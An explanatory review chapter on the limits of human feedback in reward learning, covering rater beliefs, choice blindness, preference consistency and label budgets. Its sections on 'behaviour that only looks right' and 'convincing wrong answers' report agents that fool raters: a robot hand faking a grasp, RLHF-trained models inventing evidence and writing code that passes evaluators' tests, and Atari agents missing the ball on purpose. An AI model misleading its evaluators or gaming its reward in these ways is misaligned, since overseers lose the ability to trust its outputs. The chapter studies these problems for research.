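Raters can also be wrong about the agent. The regret rule assumes perfect driving after the clip ends, but a rater may not expect that. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge an action by what would happen if the agent they imagine kept acting afterward.

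Two raters with the same goal can watch the same successful overtaking and give opposite labels because they disagree about the risk of a crash. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and overtaking gains 10 points if it works and loses 200 if the car crashes, while staying behind scores 0. A rater who believes the car crashes in 1% of such attempts values overtaking at $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 200 = 7.9$ points, and so prefers it to staying behind. A rater who believes the car crashes in 10% of them values overtaking at −11 points, and so prefers staying behind.

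According to Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal rater would judge by the best behaviour that the agent can reach after training on the labels. Assuming perfection is a mistake if the agent will always be a little clumsy, because it will learn manoeuvres that it can't carry out safely. They prove a limit on the damage under strong simplifications (noiseless answers, clips of a single step, and an agent that obeys every label). If the rater misjudges the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

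$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10, because in the worst case the agent repeats the mistake at every step.

They then simulated a walker on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The walker made some share of its moves at random, and a simulated labeller compared routes based on its own assumption about that share. The table shows the average return after training, with the labeller's assumed share in the rows and the walker's actual share in the columns.

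| Labeller assumes | Walker: 0% | Walker: 10% | Walker: 30% | Walker: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best return in three of the four columns. The exception was a walker with 10% random moves, which did better when the labeller thought it was perfect. In these figures, underrating a capable walker lowered the return from 7.92 to as little as 1.71, while assuming that the clumsier walkers were perfect lowered it by about a point or less. Dandekar and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the danger of overrating an agent, which then learns to walk near the cliffs and falls off.

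Their user study tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same road for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and took an action that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking, while in the other it held back. Before judging, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake successfully, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. The researchers told the control group that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, and gave the other groups similar instructions.

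People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the chance that the person who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group ($p = 0.229$ for the crash video and 0.847 for the good driving), so the study shows that the two videos had different effects, but not that either one changed what people would have said anyway.

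To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers had participants write about the car's driving and used GPT-4, a language model, to score each comment for safety. Scores were lower after the crash video. This check is reasonable, but it measures opinions about the car in the video, and watching a crash may make people more anxious about driving in general. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the researchers removed 113 of 259 people for failing attention checks and analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence.

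They recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations, or showing them videos of the current agent at intervals while it trains. Showing videos is in tension with their theory, in which raters should consider what the agent will be able to do after training. A rater who keeps seeing a clumsy early agent may become too cautious, and too much caution was the worse mistake in the simulation.

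### Behaviour that only looks right

In the examples so far, raters saw the behaviour accurately but misjudged what it would lead to. Sometimes they can't see the behaviour properly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it on a flat screen. Raters approved of these clips because they couldn't judge depth from the picture. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distance easier to estimate.

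Although nobody designed the hand to fool its raters, an agent will tend to learn a trick if it is easier to learn than the task and raters can't tell the two apart. This makes the problem worse than an ordinary perceptual error. A study of early clips might find that raters judge grasping very accurately, because a clumsy early agent would rarely produce the illusion.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. It proves conditions under which training on such feedback is guaranteed to produce "deceptive inflation", where the agent makes its performance look better than it is, "overjustification", where it makes an extra effort to give a good impression, or both. If the method includes an exact model of what the rater could see, it can sometimes still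 recover the rater's goal. In other realistic cases, several goals fit the feedback equally well, and no amount of feedback can determine which is right.

### Convincing wrong answers

Raters can see all of a text, unlike the robot's hand, but they often don't have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compares how accurately people judge a language model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program for a hard programming problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

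The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the 10 programming evaluators were students with experience in Python. They earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two experiments. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

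The table shows how people's judgements changed. Approval is the share of answers that evaluators accepted as correct, and its change is in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
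| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any version. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the Chatbot Arena version. With the judged arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Majority voting would do little to correct this, as with any mistake that most people share.

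The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual evaluators also got worse at judging (71%, 76% and 90% in the three experiments), so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

Their written comments suggest how this happened. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. One evaluator accepted an answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for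 the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The time limit probably explains much of the weakness on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With only three minutes, evaluators had to rely on the argument. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so the study can't show how much accuracy extra time would restore. Their setting is still relevant because, as they note, people who vote on chatbot answers may spend only a minute on each.

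### A disputed cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the claim that ordinary training produced this effect. They inspected the code and reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the code had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before the model read them. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all.

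The model was therefore unlikely to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not penalise it for being wrong. Sounding right was one of the few things it could still learn. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the model's reward increased. The original effect seems to have depended on the choice of model as well as on the missing text.

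Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they reran only one of the three experiments. The programming experiment, where approval rose most, had milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

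Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2026), a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They stand by the claim that nobody intended the model to mislead. But the original paper describes its training as standard practice and doesn't mention either choice, so readers could not have known how much the result depended on them. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

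The human results remain useful for studying raters even if the training was unrealistic. People who knew the task, had an incentive to be accurate and could see the passage accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers to reading questions. But the evidence on how often ordinary training produces such answers is now much weaker than the original paper suggests.

### Designing a test of understanding

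A study of whether raters understand enough to judge correctly should change one belief at a time, measure that belief, and include questions with known answers. The cliff game shows how each of these could work. The goal is assigned in points, so a program can calculate the right answer.

Control pairs can help separate the effect of a changed belief from compliance. In a control pair, both routes stay away from the holes and one is shorter, so the shorter one is better whatever the ground is like. Suppose that when the short route runs along an edge, 70% of people told the ground is slippery choose the longer route, compared with 25% of people told it is stable. In the control pairs, the figures are 20% and 15%. The message shifted edge choices by 45 points and control choices by 5. The 5-point shift is probably due to general caution or a wish to please, so the remaining 40 points are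 a better estimate of the effect of the belief about the ground.

Researchers can use a rater's belief more easily if they ask for a frequency instead of a rating from 1 to 5. They could ask, "If Elfie stepped on this tile 100 times, how often would she slip?" In the example at the start of this section, the shortcut saves 4 points and passes five edge tiles. Someone who answers 2 should expect a fall about 10% of the time and lose roughly 10 points on average, so they should choose the long route. At a slip rate of half a percent, the expected loss is about 2.5 points and the shortcut is better. Researchers can then score each choice against both the true ground and the rater's own belief. A choice that is wrong only by the first standard came from a misunderstanding, which better information might fix. If it is wrong by both, it is a different kind of mistake. It would also help to ask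 half of the participants about their beliefs only after they have given feedback, because the question may draw attention to the danger.

How researchers change the belief also matters. A verbal message is precise but encourages participants to comply with it. A single video of a crash is vivid but may exaggerate the risk. Showing a sample of the agent's attempts, with successes and failures in their true proportions, is closer to how a rater would learn about a real system.

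Comprehension checks are questions that anyone who understands the task should answer correctly. They catch people who are confused or inattentive, and the studies above relied heavily on them. Shaheen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed three attempts at two questions about the task. To identify people who had the risks backwards, they also used ratings of the route away from the holes, which both messages called safe. Dandekar and colleagues showed one pair in which a car hit a guardrail and another in which it ran a red light, and kept only people who strongly preferred the good driving and felt extremely confident. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial round. For programming, they hired 20 and kept 10.

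Strict checks make the data cleaner but change whom the results describe. A study that removes almost half of its participants shows what careful people can do, so the screening, like any training, becomes part of the method. Requiring extreme confidence also removes some people who are attentive but modest. Researchers should run the checks before randomly assigning people to groups, to avoid removing more people from one group than another, as happened in the delivery-game experiments. Where that isn't possible, they should report how many people each group lost and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

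An easy check shows only that people are paying attention. Someone who notices a car hitting a guardrail may still be unable to judge a risky overtaking manoeuvre. To test whether people can make such judgements, a study needs hard items with known answers, including convincing mistakes like those a trained system produces. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had all passed a trial round, but they still misjudged nearly half or more of the trained models' answers. Varying the time limit on these items would show whether people can't judge them or just need more time.

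The last step is to fit a reward function to each group's feedback, which neither Shaheen and colleagues nor Dandekar and colleagues did with their participants' answers. Since everyone has the same assigned goal, the learned rewards should match, and any gap between them measures how much the false belief affected the learned reward. Researchers could then fit the rewards again using each rater's stated belief about slipping in place of the true figure. If the gap closes, researchers can correct for the misunderstanding by asking raters a few extra questions about what they believe.

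## Are people's preferences stable enough to learn from?

A rater who sees the behaviour clearly and understands the environment may still answer the same question differently next week. Preference-learning methods can handle some of this inconsistency, because the Bradley-Terry model allows a rater with a mild preference for A to sometimes pick B. But the model assumes that the rater has a preference in the first place, and that the chance of picking A doesn't change with the day, the wording of the question or the position of A on the screen.

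### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the data that train language models. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were barely related on several issues. Many of them seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Offering "I don't know" as an option changes survey results a great deal. A rater who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may also have no opinion and give a score anyway.

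A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. People choose differently when told that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They also sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, so a method that learns from comparisons and one that learns from ratings could learn opposite preferences from the same person.

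Raters can also attach different meanings to the same word. Suppose someone who has lost their job asks a chatbot for help, and it can reply with sympathy or with a list of vacancies. Raters who take "helpful" to mean supportive will pick the sympathy, and those who take it to mean practical will pick the list. They may agree about what the person needs most and still give opposite labels. A retest won't reveal this, so researchers have to interview raters about how they read the instructions, or test whether different groups interpret the same question differently.

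### Four checks for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Temporal consistency: this is test-retest agreement. Low consistency suggests non-attitudes.
2. Framing consistency: the rater judges two versions of an item that differ only in wording. Low consistency suggests constructed preferences.
3. Order consistency: the rater judges the same two answers in both orders. Low consistency suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
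4. Cross-item consistency: the rater judges different items that bear on the same value, such as privacy. Low consistency suggests that the rater has no settled position on it.

Most preference datasets don't contain the repeated items that these checks need, so the researchers used similar items from two datasets instead. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

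Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, people scored two different answers and may have liked one better. In PluriHarms, no two prompts were identical, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven prompt pairs. According to their more detailed analysis, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores came from people who gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as they should have.

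The strictest check used only the 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
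| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

People sometimes give the same answer very different scores, but the table doesn't show how often, because the researchers didn't count the repeated answers that received similar scores. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretation. They decided that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes. The rater who gave one greeting 10, 50 and 100 may instead have been clicking through the opening of each conversation, or scoring the greeting against the other answers on the screen.

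To test the effect of framing, the researchers used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

The average scores for these pairs are more informative than the extreme cases. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted scores in a common direction, and adding more raters would not remove the difference. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, so the individual differences cancelled out as random errors do. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. One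 of the app prompts asks for "detailed steps" and the other rules out exploiting the flaws, so a careful rater could score them differently.

### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it doesn't average out like random noise.

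This result doesn't use any of the repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and topic:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same topic. A ratio near 1 means the topic is a poor predictor of the score. The study then splits the raters at the median ratio.

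A person can have good reasons to give different scores to prompts on the same topic. Suppose two people rate six harmless questions and six prompts about self-harm, of which three ask how to keep someone safe and three ask for methods. One person gives every self-harm prompt 90. The other gives the safety questions 20 and the requests for methods 90. Both give the harmless questions 10, and both would repeat every score exactly if asked again. The first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1.2, so the filter would keep only the first person. This would also raise the average harm score, because the first person is stricter. The 13-point gap could therefore arise because some people judge by topic and others by the details of the request, even if everyone's preferences are stable.

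The 18.6% needs similar care. To calculate it, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%), and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. Together these come to nearly 19%, so the 18.6% may combine reversals from both groups. The analysis lacks the most important comparison, which is how many verdicts would change if the researchers kept a random half of the raters. Almost any change of panel will reverse a few verdicts on prompts where opinion is close to evenly split.

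Removing raters is also a choice about whose values count. Here it would have moved the labels towards the stricter raters, with no evidence that they were right. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between topics accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. If people are inconsistent mainly on certain topics, researchers should examine how they ask about those topics before they remove any raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

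### Choices that people did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested more directly how firmly people hold to their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of these choices, they saw the answer they had picked on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead.

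People did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. In one case, a participant had picked an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went unnoticed.

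It would be a mistake to read the 91% as an error rate for preference labels. A rater's label is the choice they click, and in ordinary data collection nobody swaps it afterwards. The result matters only if failing to notice a swap is a sign that the original choice meant little. Participants' explanations give some evidence on this:

| What the explanation matched | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said the answer was not the one they chose | 9% |
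| The answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Neither (for example, "Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they were looking at a different answer. They had apparently kept their preference and not read the new text closely. Eleven participants objected to a swap at least once, and nine more never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Only the 21% who gave reasons drawn from the swapped answer seem to have changed their preference, and even they may only have been doing as asked, since people can name an answer's merits without thinking it is the better one.

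Weak preferences probably also contributed. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and participants agreed with its labels only 56% of the time. People have little reason to remember which answer they picked when the two are about equally good.

A retest, which Wu didn't include, could separate memory from preference. At the end of the session, researchers would show the original pairs again, without any swap, and ask people to choose again. Suppose people repeat 80% of their choices on pairs that were never swapped. If they repeat 78% on the swapped pairs, they forgot what they had chosen but would choose it again. If they repeat only 55%, the swap changed their preference. Wu cites earlier experiments with faces in which the swap carried over into later choices. Asking "Which of these did you choose earlier?" about other pairs would measure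 memory separately.

### How much damage a standard check can miss

Wu then tested how unstable labels would affect a reward model. After randomly reversing the labels on between 10% and 50% of about 160,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, Wu trained two language models of different sizes on them as reward models. Wu measured accuracy on held-out pairs and the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

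The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half when 33% were wrong. Accuracy changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong, declines that could easily go unnoticed in a routine quality check.

Random label errors can halve the margin between two answers without changing their ranking. If raters prefer A to B 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.9 points. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only about 80% of the time, and the gap falls to 1.4. The margin shrinks because the reward model has correctly learned that the labels are less reliable, but the ranking still determines which answer a system prefers. For the same reason, random errors mostly make learning slower and more expensive, as the curves from simulated feedback show.

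More worryingly, a reward model trained on corrupted labels sometimes picked a different answer from the one trained on the original labels. The smaller model did this on 11% of new pairs when 10% of labels were wrong, and on 20% when 30% were wrong. Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because the original model was wrong about a third of the time, so some changes were improvements. When half of the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, the smaller model partly ranked answers by length.

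To see whether this affects behaviour, Wu used a language model to generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, and then scored the selected answers with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. This was only a partial test, because the model used for the final scoring was trained on the same imperfect labels.

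Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest did much less harm. By contrast, Li and colleagues had found on the Walker task that errors between similar clips did less harm than random ones. The experiments differ in almost everything else, so neither result is a reliable guide to how much errors on close calls matter for another method. Wu argues that real raters' errors would fall on close calls, but the study with people didn't test this. The evidence came from language models acting as judges, which were more likely to accept a swap when their first preference was weak.

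### Three psychiatrists

If ordinary raters are unreliable, companies might hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this in mental health, where a bad answer can do serious harm. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, potential harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

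The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

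Raters disagreed more about answers on suicide than about those on ADHD (their scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean, compared with 0.46). According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but in its table disagreement is slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help. The third looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. This psychiatrist gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of answers a 2 on this factor. The first was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional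 help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, that more training wouldn't remove it, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's clinical judgement. The interviews alone can't establish this, because people readily give good reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's participants did. The long run of 2s is better evidence, since carelessness is unlikely to produce it and it fits the strict rule the psychiatrist described. But no psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

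Some of the disagreement would also disappear in a method that learns from comparisons. Jafari and colleagues used an intraclass correlation that counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist always scores two points below another, their scores never match, yet they always agree on which of two answers is better. The researchers have released the ratings, so others could convert them into comparisons and measure how much disagreement remains.

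The psychiatrists may have interpreted the "boundaries" factor differently. Researchers could test this by splitting it into questions of fact, such as "Does the answer state that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?", and a question of value, such as "Should an answer to this message do these things?" If the psychiatrists agree on the facts but differ on the value, their disagreement is real. If they no longer disagree once the questions are specific, the original disagreement came from the word "boundaries".

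### People who know that an AI is learning from them

Raters may also answer differently because they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. In each of five experiments, the researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

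According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share. They kept doing so even after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained anything.

The researchers didn't ask participants why they acted as they did. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that participants may not have felt much obligation to make AI fairer, and may just have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) contrast an intuitive response based on social norms with a deliberate attempt to gain more money.

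It isn't obvious which behaviour a method should learn. Someone who accepts \$1 for themselves but wants an AI to insist on fairness has two preferences, one about their own money and one about how machines should behave. A company that asks raters how a chatbot ought to answer probably wants to learn the second. A method that learns from how people drive or shop relies on their behaviour reflecting the first, but people who know about the training may stop acting on that preference. A user study should therefore give participants the same information about what their answers are for as the method's eventual raters will have.

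Raters' preferences might also shift with their emotional state. Someone who spends hours reading about violence or self-harm may come to prefer different answers, and if a whole team shifts in the same direction, majority voting won't cancel the change. This is still a hypothesis. A proposed audit would look for signs of distress in the writing of publicly available language models, but even a positive result would be weak evidence about raters, because a model can pick up an emotional style from the text it learned from before any rater saw its answers. A more direct test would have people compare the same kind of neutral answers before and after reading a block of distressing material, while a control group reads something dull instead.

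### Telling noise, disagreement and missing preferences apart

Retests can also show why a group is evenly divided. Suppose 50 raters judge one pair of answers and split 25 to 25. If all 50 are choosing at random, about 25 will repeat their first choice on a retest. If they hold firm but opposite views, and each choice matches the rater's view 89% of the time, about 40 will.

Repeating the same question can't identify every cause of inconsistent answers, so a study also needs reworded questions, control pairs with an obvious answer, and more than one rater for each pair.

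| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Different raters | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Often differ, even on obvious pairs | Often differ | Answers improve with more time or better pay |
| Real disagreement | Mostly match | Often differ | Differences remain when the questions are specific |
| Different readings of a word | Mostly match | Often differ | Differences shrink when specific questions replace the word |
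| Preference formed on the spot | Match if the wording stays the same, change if it doesn't | May shift together | The same rewording moves most people the same way |
| No preference | Match about half the time, although obvious pairs match | Split about evenly | Many people choose "no preference" when they can |

A "no preference" button is hard to interpret, because participants may press it just to finish quickly. To check for this, researchers could give the button to a random half of the participants and make the other half choose. Suppose the first group often presses the button on certain pairs. If people in the second group repeat their choices on those pairs only about half the time, participants probably have no preference there. If they repeat their choices reliably, the first group was probably saving effort.

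The timing of repeats also matters, because careless errors should appear within one session, while a change of mind may take a week. If people repeat 85% of their choices an hour later and 70% a week later, their preferences may have drifted, or remembering their earlier choices may have raised the first figure. Adding a few pairs that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and asking people whether they have seen each pair before, would show how much they remember.

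Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeated items should make up 5 to 8% of each rater's work, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost. With 20 repeats, a rater who matches 80% of their earlier answers could plausibly have a true rate from about 62% to 98%. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other raters by reliability or to justify discarding the lower half. By pooling the repeats from 50 raters, researchers can estimate the group's rate to within a few percentage points, and they can break it down by type of question to find the types on which people have no stable preference.

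## How much feedback can people give, and how much does the method need?

Even a rater whose preferences are clear and stable has limited time. Papers often summarize the feedback a method requires as one number, the label budget, which merges three quantities: how many labels the algorithm needs before the system behaves acceptably; how many labels one person can give before they tire, leave or run out of questions; and how many usable labels are collected per hour, which depends on both speed and accuracy. A simulated labeller can estimate only the first, because it answers instantly and never tires.

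### The early label budgets

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of rater time. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games using comparisons and recordings of an expert player. Their full budget was 6,800 labels, and they also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of it. They estimated that a rater gives 750 labels an hour, so the full budget would take about nine hours and the smallest about an hour and a half.

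Both teams ran most of their experiments with simulated labels and used people as a check. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found human labels anywhere from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 to 5,500 simulated ones. The exceptions went in both directions:

| Task | Study | Human labels, compared with simulated | Researchers' explanation |
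|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Christiano and colleagues | Better | Instructions to prefer an upright robot turned out to help it learn |
| Enduro (car racing) | Christiano and colleagues | Better | Raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car |
| Qbert | Christiano and colleagues | Worse; the agent never beat the first level | Short clips of this game may be confusing |
| Beamrider | Ibarz and colleagues | Better | Raters probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
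| Breakout, Pong | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | Raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | Raters punished deaths, which the game's score ignores, and wrong labels did unusual harm |

Rewarding progress as well as results helped in Enduro but hurt in Pong and Breakout, where the agents sometimes missed the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. A label budget based on simulation can also be too small for people. In Pong, the agent solved the game with very few comparisons when the labels were simulated, but with human labels it kept improving as the budget grew. These results are rough, since Christiano and colleagues trained only one agent per task on human labels.

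The timing of labels matters too. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels often at the start of training and less often later, so that the reward model would be good early on and still keep up with the agent. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, which could bunch the labels around whatever the agent was doing at the time. One contractor's irregular schedule disrupted the run for Hopper, the one-legged robot, which received its 700 labels but not at the right times.

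The number of labels needed also depends on the algorithm that learns from them. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents, trained without the expert's recordings, with those of Christiano and colleagues. On Beamrider, the Ibarz agent scored about 3,000 after 6,800 simulated labels, while the Christiano agent had scored 10,000 after 3,300. On Enduro, the Ibarz agent scored 1,600 and the Christiano agent scored 0. Researchers therefore can't carry a label budget over from one system and task to another without testing it.

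### What recent methods claim to need

Recent budgets are much smaller. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports tests with 10 to 100 comparisons. Its agents learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so they don't need new labels each time their behaviour changes. The paper also reports better results than other methods on Atari games with real human labels.

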